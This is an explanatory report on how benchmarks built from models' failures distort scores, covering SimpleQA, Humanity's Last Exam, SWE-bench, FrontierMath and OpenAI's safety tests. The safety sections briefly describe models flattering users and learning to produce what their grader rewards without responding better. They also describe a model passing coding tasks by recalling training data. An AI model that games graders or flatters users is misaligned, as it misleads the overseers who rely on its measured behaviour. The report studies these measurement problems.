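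### Google DeepMind's cleaned version

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source page with another question or closely resembled one, along with 809 whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers. After balancing the topics and answer types, they had 1,218 left. They then compared the answer key with the original sources and with what search-equipped models found. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources and 44 with numerical answers that the sources did not support to within 5%, and they corrected some other answers.

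The 145 removed questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. A higher error rate was likely, because Haas and colleagues had already selected for difficulty. When several questions shared a source, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, if there was one. They favoured hard questions in most of the other cuts too. All these cuts left about 40% of the questions. By Guo's formula, they could have raised a 3% error rate to at most about 7%, even if every faulty question survived. The rest of the difference must come from a stricter standard or from errors that OpenAI's trainers missed.

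Cleaning made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues finally discarded 73 questions that all three models had solved. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4% to 55.6%. Like the SMART filter, discarding these questions could not change the order of the three models. But the earlier preference for questions that all three had failed biases the test against those models.

The changes in score largely fit this. The average F-score across 13 models barely differed between the two versions of the test, but four models had statistically significant changes. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filter model, lost 4.0 and 4.4. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the filter, gained 2.9. The Gemini models' scores changed by 1.4 points or less, although one of their predecessors was also in the filter. The cleaning and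 the new mix of topics also changed the test, so the selection may not account for all of GPT-4o's loss.

There is little sign that Google made the test favour its own models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both versions, but its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3.

### Why half wrong on SimpleQA isn't half wrong in use

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported a "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA of 49% for GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and 52% for an updated version. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT was wrong about half the time. Accuracy was 46% and 44%, so the hallucination rate appears to be the share of all SimpleQA questions that the model answered incorrectly, with most of the remaining 5% or so unattempted.

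People seldom ask ChatGPT when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the trainers had removed every question that four models all got right. ChatGPT can also search the web, whereas SimpleQA tests memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools scored almost perfectly on their version of SimpleQA.

Suppose one in 50 of a user's questions is as hard as those in SimpleQA, and the model gets half of these wrong and 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 2%. If one in five is that hard, the rate is about 11%. The SimpleQA score is the same in both cases, because it doesn't measure how often users ask such questions.

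GPT-4o's error rate varies widely by task. It was wrong on 61% of SimpleQA. On the Wikipedia questions that Bang and colleagues used, it was wrong on 45% of those it attempted, so obscure facts produce a high error rate even when questions aren't selected because a model got them wrong. In a news summarisation test that Bang and colleagues also cite, its hallucination rate was 1.5%.

For GPT-5, the nearest figures come from OpenAI's tests on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. As Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* summarises them, about 1.1% of the claims by GPT-5 Thinking were incorrect, and 7.3% of its responses contained at least one major error. This was the version that reasons before answering, so the contrast with GPT-5 Instant's 49% isn't due to the questions alone. The two figures also show that an error rate depends on whether one counts claims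 or whole responses. (OpenAI's other factuality test, on conversations that users had flagged for errors, is again selected on failure.)

News reports can be misread in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Opus 5 a hallucination rate of 50% and adds that this raises questions about the model's reliability in high-stakes work. The rate, measured by the company Artificial Analysis, rose because the model answers more often when it is uncertain.

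The SimpleQA rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same questions. With 4,326 questions, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5 Instant's two rates is about 1.1 points, so the rise from 49% to 52% probably reflects a real but small decline in accuracy on questions of this kind. Vibe-Eval's 100 hard prompts are too few to detect a change this small.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

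Developers now often report scores on the cleaned version, usually as the percentage of correct answers. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 70.2% in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's web version of the model's system card. Both companies have since released newer models. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces Google's comparison with its rivals, which gave GPT-5.1 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.3%. Haas and colleagues had measured 50.9% for the earlier GPT-5, so the rivals' scores probably depend heavily on how Google ran the models.

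Abstention still affects these scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 6.5% right in Anthropic's tests. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that, in its own runs of the test, Haiku declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score after subtracting the wrong answers was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5.

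In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. When it tried nine such instructions on 12 models, the share of questions that models declined fell on average from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure factual recall more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model would decline a question it can't answer. Epoch AI retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction.

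## Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answer keys among the questions that models fail

Checking an answer in Humanity's Last Exam usually takes an expert in the field, whereas anyone with a search engine can check most of the answers to SimpleQA's obscure questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, and it became a common test of the most capable models. Its organisers admitted a question only if models from several companies failed it. Later audits judged between 15% and 29% of the answers to be wrong or disputed, depending on the subject and the method.

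### Six models and a five-minute check

Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Each question needed one clear answer that a quick web search would not turn up. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

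Before accepting a question, the submission system tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If the question had no image, the system also tried the text-only models o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. These went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in relevant fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers commented on each question so that its writer could improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. The public exam now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private so that they can check whether a model has memorised the public ones.

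The reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. With 13,000 specialised questions, the organisers probably could not have asked for much more. But as a result, for many questions only the writer had worked out the answer, whereas SimpleQA's trainers had answered each other's questions independently. If a contributor to the exam made a mistake, the system could mark all six models wrong for giving the right answer.

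Guo's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys, about the rate OpenAI estimated for the finished SimpleQA, and the models failed all of these questions, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the attempts may include several versions of the same question and the reviewers removed some of the faulty ones.

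### Several targets instead of one

Using several target models makes the test fairer to each of them. In the first section's example, models A and B each solved 700 of 1,000 questions, and B solved 120 of the 300 that A failed. A filter that uses both models keeps only the 180 questions that both failed, so A and B tie at 0%, as two equally able models should. But a third model, C, that also solved 700 of the 1,000, including 60 of those 180, would score 33% and appear far better than A and B, although all three are equally able.

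The filter puts a group of models at a disadvantage instead of just one. Any model outside the group still benefits, including the next model from a company that has one in the group. The filter also hides real differences between the models in the group. If B had solved only 500 of the original questions, it would still have tied with A at 0%.

Four of the six models that screened the exam's text questions came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic, so the filter did not weigh the companies equally either. Adding models to the filter also raises the share of wrong answer keys, as it did in Guo's test on photographs.

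These are the first scores that Phan and colleagues report. The marked models were used in the filter. The last two models answered only the questions without images.

| Model | Used in the filter | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5 |
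| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4 |

The four filter models had already failed almost all of these questions, so their scores come largely from regression to the mean and guessing. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and failed all the others would score up to about 5% on average, which is higher than the scores of three of the four. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

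The table can't show how large the selection bias is. o3-mini scored 5.4 points higher than o1, and some of that lead may exist only because the filter used o1 and not o3-mini. Grok 2 was also outside the filter and scored only 3.0%, but several models had already failed each question, and some of those models were probably stronger than Grok 2. Separating bias from ability would require all these models' scores on the questions the filter rejected, as in the experiment by Phang and colleagues.

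### How many of the answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

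The organisers had run their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve about 200 questions in full, and used the results to find types of question that often had problems, such as those that depended on rounding. After removing or revising similar questions, they audited another 200. Phan and colleagues put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. For a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 20%.

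In reply to FutureHouse, the organisers also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Phan and colleagues argue that a single reviewer is unreliable because sometimes only one of several experts knew the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. They add that some questions draw on what contributors learned from their own research, which a literature search may not confirm.

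The first argument is a good reason to prefer 18% to 25%. The second is a weaker defence of the exam. An answer that rests on one researcher's experience may be right, but if other experts can't confirm it, a model that gives a different answer is not clearly wrong. Even the organisers' lower figure of 15.4% is five times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, and nearly twice the 8.0% that o1 scored.

### Scores on corrected questions

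The most extensive revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, whose Qwen team also builds language models. It reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's reviewers weighed the results alongside the experts' opinions. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

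For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are marked uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. Most of the problem questions in physics, engineering and the humanities are in this group. In mathematics and biology, the reviewers could usually decide, and they found more than a third of the answers to the problem questions invalid.

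Some of the errors are clear. One key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage behind a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. A mathematics key gave a general formula that fails when checked against the first few cases. Other errors depend on how one reads the question. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. Test-takers must give the share of drafted words that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The key's answer was slightly less than all, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly all, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

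Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect the score. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested models on the whole exam and, separately, on the items whose question or answer they had changed. They left out questions with images and averaged five runs.

| Model | Whole exam, original (%) | Whole exam, revised (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, revised (%) |
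|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

(Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both columns, and the gains that the paper gives in its text differ slightly from those in its table, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.)

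The corrections raised every model's score on the whole exam by 8 to 12 points without changing the models' order. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam is 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam, or roughly 560 questions. On that many questions, chance could explain GPT-5.2's lead of 2.3 points over Opus 4.6, but not the rise of about 30 to 40 points that followed the corrections.

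Zhai and colleagues changed about 26% of the questions, which is also an estimate of how many were faulty. That is much closer to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology than to the organisers' 15.4% for the whole exam, and it doesn't count any faults among the 689 uncertain questions. Zhai and colleagues probably applied a stricter standard than the organisers, since they also changed questions that were only badly specified.

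Once corrected, the changed questions were easier than the others. We can infer from the table that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged, and it scored 52.5% on those they changed. For Grok 4.1, the figures are about 24% and 43%. We would expect this if many of the faulty questions were never especially hard and had entered the exam because their answer keys were wrong.

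Another possible explanation is that the new keys lean towards the answers that models tend to give, because language models proposed some of the repairs and helped to check them. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, but an expert who sees the same answer from several models may be inclined to accept it. Telling the two explanations apart would require new experts to answer a sample of the changed questions without seeing any model's answer.

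Wrong keys also distorted the exam's results on confidence. Phan and colleagues had asked each model how sure it was, and reported that models were often confident and wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from answers that the old key wrongly rejected. On the whole exam, the error fell less, from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence remained.

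### Passes that an audit of failures misses

Zhai and colleagues reviewed every question, but many audits cover only the questions that models fail. OpenAI's February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and found more than half of them defective. An expert review had missed these defects in 2024, when three engineers examined each of 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in the benchmark.

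This benchmark uses automatic tests instead of an answer key. A model receives the description of a software bug and must write a fix without seeing the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task's description, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so a model that repairs only the described bug still fails.

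OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting had appeared in a particular version of the software. It had evidently learned this from public release notes during training, so it passed by remembering a detail that a capable programmer could not have worked out.

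Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score on the 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had been trained on, and stopped reporting scores. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and has since audited that benchmark too, using an automated system that examines models' attempts and the records of their failures.

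Auditing only the answers marked wrong can make a model's score less accurate. Suppose a grader marks a model right on 800 of 1,000 questions. Of the 200 failures, 50 are correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Of the 800 passes, 40 are undeserved because the model matched a wrong key, remembered the answer or made two errors that cancelled out. An audit of the failures alone would find the 50 and raise the score from 80% to 85%, but the true score is 81%.

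An audit of failures can only raise a score, and the model whose failures the auditors chose benefits most. A rival's correct answers to other faulty questions stay marked as wrong. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of the questions the model passed, even though most of those passes will turn out to be sound.

The exam also gives credit for some wrong answers, although it is hard to say how many. In the original version, the grader accepted 20% of Opus 4.6's answers to the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed. Some of those answers were probably right, since a revision could clarify a question without altering its key. Others must have matched a wrong key, either because the model repeated the question writer's mistake or because the published answers were in its training data.

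### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Reviewing every question by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the likely faulty ones first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does this using the passes and failures of many models together. Models are usually summarised by their average score, which is justified only if that score contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. The paper shows that, if it does, the chance of a correct answer must follow the formula behind AdvScore, with every slope set to 1. That chance rises with skill on every question, so a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other right, and no two questions should be negatively correlated.

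Suppose 80 models take a test, and we split them by total score into a stronger and a weaker half. On a sound question, 36 of the 40 stronger models and 20 of the 40 weaker ones might be marked correct. If only 4 of the stronger models but 15 of the weaker ones are marked correct on another question, the key may be wrong, or a misunderstanding may lead to the keyed answer. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with the others and send the 50 most suspicious questions to an expert.

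They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models on each. On the benchmark where it worked best, the experts confirmed that 42 of 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents 84% as the result across all nine, but the paper gives it as the maximum. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method also helped find 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

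The method examines passes as well as failures, so it can find questions that reward the wrong answers. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses heavy slang to ask for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" as a character in a graphic novel. It tests whether a model will write an ethnic stereotype about a woman. Models that didn't know "bird" was slang for a woman wrote about an actual bird and scored higher. An audit of failures would not have examined those answers.

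Other flagged questions were sound but were graded incorrectly. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" as the answer to a GSM8K problem about the price of popsicles. Such faults can badly distort a ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second from the top after it.

The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were faulty, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, no single statistic found all 88 of the questions, out of 997, that the earlier revision had marked as invalid. The method can also flag a valid question if the question needs a skill that most of the test doesn't, since a model may have that skill without doing well overall. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend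 to make the same mistakes.

The method would have been little use on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out. If nearly every model fails a question, the method has hardly any passes to compare, so a wrong answer key looks the same as a very hard question. It becomes more useful as some models begin to succeed, but by then people have been quoting the scores for months.

According to Stanford HAI, benchmark developers had a mixed reaction to the work. Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to maintaining their benchmarks.

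### FrontierMath and the speed of saturation

Epoch AI maintains its benchmarks, and its corrections to FrontierMath show how many errors peer review can miss. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

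Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample, from which it estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers finished checking, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

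The second reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking a hard problem properly takes nearly as long as solving it. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so it had become worth investigating where their answers differed from the key. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

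When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so this score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. If the answer keys for all 19 were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the first version. Without these changes, GPT-6 Astra's score might have levelled off near 62%, and readers could have thought that models still had plenty of room to improve on the tier.

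The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% in the first results to 40.4% in Zhai and colleagues' tests in early 2026, and models have improved considerably since. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. If about a quarter of the questions are faulty, a model that knows every right answer might score only 75% to 80% on the original version. Differences between models would become hard to interpret well before scores reached that level, because wrong answer keys would cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

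Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, has no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so a writer's mistaken solution can't cause a correct proof to fail, though someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean accurately. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

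This set is also hard because it contains only problems that no one had yet solved. AI systems had already settled several open problems before August 2026, but those successes don't count towards anyone's score. The set is also shrinking quickly, and Epoch AI now lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, by people or by AI.

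## OpenAI's safety tests built from its own models' failures

The hard sets described so far test what models know and can work out. OpenAI also builds safety tests from its own models' failures, which here are responses that its policies forbid, such as helping a user harass someone. It publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT, it can compare results on a hard set with real use, and in several cases it has published both figures. An update to GPT-5 removed about 90% of the failures on one mental-health test, while OpenAI estimated that it removed 65% of them in real conversations.

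### Why OpenAI replaced its refusal test

OpenAI's older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, checked whether a model would comply with requests for hateful text, illicit advice and other forbidden content. By August 2025 recent models scored close to 100%, which was too high for the test to show small changes in safety, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI moved to a harder set called the Production Benchmarks. Each item is a conversation, usually with several rounds of messages, and the tested model writes the next reply. A language model grades the reply, and the score is the share of replies that break no OpenAI policy.

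The conversations come from "production", the industry's word for real use, but the name can mislead because OpenAI picked them for their difficulty. The GPT-5 card called them "representative of production data", which sounds like a representative sample. In an October 2025 addendum to the card, OpenAI explained that it had built the set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Later cards repeat the warning and call the conversations representative of challenging examples.

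The harder set revealed changes that a saturated test would probably have missed. GPT-5's main chat model scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in several categories, and the declines in threatening hate and sexual exploitation were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation failures and judged them low in severity.

A decline on such a set is better evidence than a gain of the same size. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, even though the selection would have favored GPT-5 if OpenAI included some of GPT-4o's failures in the set.

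### The October 2025 mental-health update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those in which a user seems emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and those about self-harm or suicide. For each kind, OpenAI ran an automatic test on more than 1,000 hard conversations, estimated how responses changed in production traffic, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate responses.

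| | Automatic test, August to October | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in production | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 93% | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 51% to 98% | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

(The announcement gives October scores of 92% and 97% in the first two rows. The addendum has 92.6% and 97.6%, so the announcement seems to have dropped the decimals.)

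In the first row, the model's failure rate on the test conversations fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a drop of about 90%. OpenAI had selected those conversations because they were likely to draw out undesired responses, so the 72.7% doesn't show that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of conversations with people in crisis. The production figures don't show how often it failed either, because OpenAI published only the relative change. A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

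All three measures improved in all three areas, so the update very probably made the model better. The measures differ in how much improvement they showed and in which area it was largest. The clinicians found the largest improvement in self-harm, where the automatic test found the smallest.

The automatic test and the production estimate differ in the first two rows but are nearly equal for self-harm. The August model already passed 77% of the self-harm test, so its failures can't have made up much of that set. It failed about half of the emotional-reliance test and nearly three-quarters of the mental-health test.

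The rest of the addendum's results fit this too. OpenAI had written the mental-health and emotional-reliance sets for this update and ran the August model on them afterwards. On the other 11 categories of the Production Benchmarks, the largest fall in failures was 58%, and failures on extremism rose slightly. But the two new sets covered the problems the update was meant to fix, so failures on them would probably have fallen a lot even without selection bias.

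### Selection, training, baselines and graders

Selection could explain the whole gap between the automatic test and production. Suppose the August model fails 100 of 1,000 sensitive conversations and the October model fails 35, a fall of 65%. The August model also fails 10 of those 35, and the other 25 are new failures. On a hard set made of the August model's 100 failures, the October model fails only 10, an apparent fall of 90%, because the set excludes the 25 new failures.

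In this example the August model would have scored 0% on the hard set, but it scored 27%. Regression to the mean could account for part of that score. The rest suggests that OpenAI selected less strictly, perhaps by using several models' failures. Looser selection would explain less of the gap.

A fixed set of difficult prompts can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, on messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy fell slightly more, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

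Training is another possible cause. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired responses in sensitive conversations, and used them both to train the model and to measure the result. This is reasonable if the guides describe good care, and outside clinicians had reviewed them. But a model can also learn to produce what its grader rewards, such as a sentence recommending professional help, without otherwise responding better. The production estimate relies on the same guides, so this would mostly create a gap between those two measures and the clinicians' ratings.

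The clinicians also used a different baseline, comparing the October model with GPT-4o, whereas the other two measures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Suppose that GPT-4o gave undesired responses in 11.5% of sensitive conversations, the August model in 20% and the October model in 7%. The October model's rate would then be 65% lower than the August model's and 39% lower than GPT-4o's. Those are the figures in the first row of the table, so the different baselines could produce that gap even if everyone agreed about every response. These rates are invented, but GPT-5's main chat model had done worse than GPT-4o on several other Production Benchmarks.

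The production figures may also reflect changes other than the new model. ChatGPT had begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models, and OpenAI attributes the fall in self-harm failures to both the update and added safeguards. The automatic test ran only the model. If other safeguards produced part of the 65%, the model's own improvement in real use was smaller.

Finally, the graders may have counted different things as failures. The announcement describes the automatic score as the share of responses that comply with the behaviour OpenAI wants, while the addendum describes it as the share that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. A cold, unhelpful reply to someone in distress could fail under the first description but pass under the second. If the update removed most of the dangerous replies but fewer of the merely poor ones, a clinician who marked down both would find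 a smaller drop in failures than the automatic grader would.

OpenAI could separate these causes with the data it has. Clinicians and the automatic grader could both score the August and October models' replies to the same random sample of sensitive conversations. Because the replies would be the same, any difference between the two sets of results would come from the grading.

Even a random sample is hard to draw, because these conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. In a million messages, it finds 90 of the 100 real cases and flags about 1,000 others, so only 8% of the flagged messages are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If the grader also marks a few ordinary conversations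 as failures, and the update doesn't change how often this happens, the estimated improvement will be smaller than the real one.

### Clinicians who disagree on a quarter of the verdicts

Clinicians judged whether each response was desirable or undesirable, and any two of them agreed 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each marked 70% of responses as desirable at random would still agree on 58% of them.

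To see what this means for the results, suppose that each response has a correct verdict, that every clinician finds it with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 74% implies that a clinician's accuracy, a, is about 85%. A clinician with that accuracy would mark about 15% of perfect responses as undesirable. Single verdicts therefore can't confirm that a model is 93% compliant, and using them to distinguish it from a model that is 98% compliant would require a very large sample.

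Errors of this kind also shrink the measured improvement. Suppose the true rate of undesired responses falls from 30% to 10.5%, which is a fall of 65%. Clinicians who are right 85% of the time would mark 36% of the earlier responses as undesired and about 22% of the later ones, a fall of only 38%. Disagreement among clinicians could thus account for most of the gap between their 39% and the production estimate of 65%, even with the same baseline. (If the raters' error rates are known, one can correct for them.)

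The clinicians also rated fairly small samples, with 677 responses in the first area, 507 in the second and 630 in the third. These add up to the total of just over 1,800 that OpenAI gives for all the models compared, so each model probably wrote only part of each sample. If GPT-4o and the new model each wrote half of the 677, and clinicians disliked 40% of GPT-4o's responses, the 95% confidence interval around the 39% fall would run from about 23% to 51%.

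More ratings per response would reduce the random errors, but not disagreements about what good care is. One psychiatrist may want a chatbot to tell the user that a delusion is false, while another may think it should calm the user first. The calculation above assumes that one of them is right.

Disputes about facts are easier to settle than disputes about the best reply to a frightened user, because checkers can look facts up. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared an automatic grader of factual claims with human checkers and found only 75% agreement, about the same as between clinicians. Its staff then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the humans did.

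### 17.8% of hard prompts, 0.056% of ordinary turns

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for both hard and representative prompts. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the hard harassment conversations. From the representative prompts, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of all conversation turns would contain a reply that might break the harassment policy.

The first figure is more than 300 times the second, partly because the hard set was selected for failure. The hard set also consists entirely of conversations that involve harassment, while most of ChatGPT's traffic does not. If one turn in 100 involved harassment, a failure rate of 0.056% across all turns would mean a rate of 5.6% on those turns. If one in 500 did, the rate would be 28%, which is worse than on the hard set. To learn how reliably the model handles such requests in ordinary use, one would also need to know how often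 users make them.

OpenAI obtained the estimate by resampling, which it also calls deployment simulation. It took recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removed details that could identify users. It then discarded the last reply in each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and used an automatic grader to label it. OpenAI did not select these conversations for a model's failures, so the estimate has no selection bias against GPT-5.4 or in favour of its successor.

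The method has other biases. The older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the user was responding to them. If GPT-5.5 would have refused a request at the start, that conversation might have ended there instead of reaching the turn that OpenAI tested. Users' requests also change over time, and OpenAI can't always reconstruct everything the older model had access to.

OpenAI can measure some of this error by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own last replies. The same model in the same conversations should break the rules about as often as it did originally. The rates differed, and OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. It expects the true rate of violations to be lower than the estimate, because ChatGPT has safeguards outside the model that the test leaves out.

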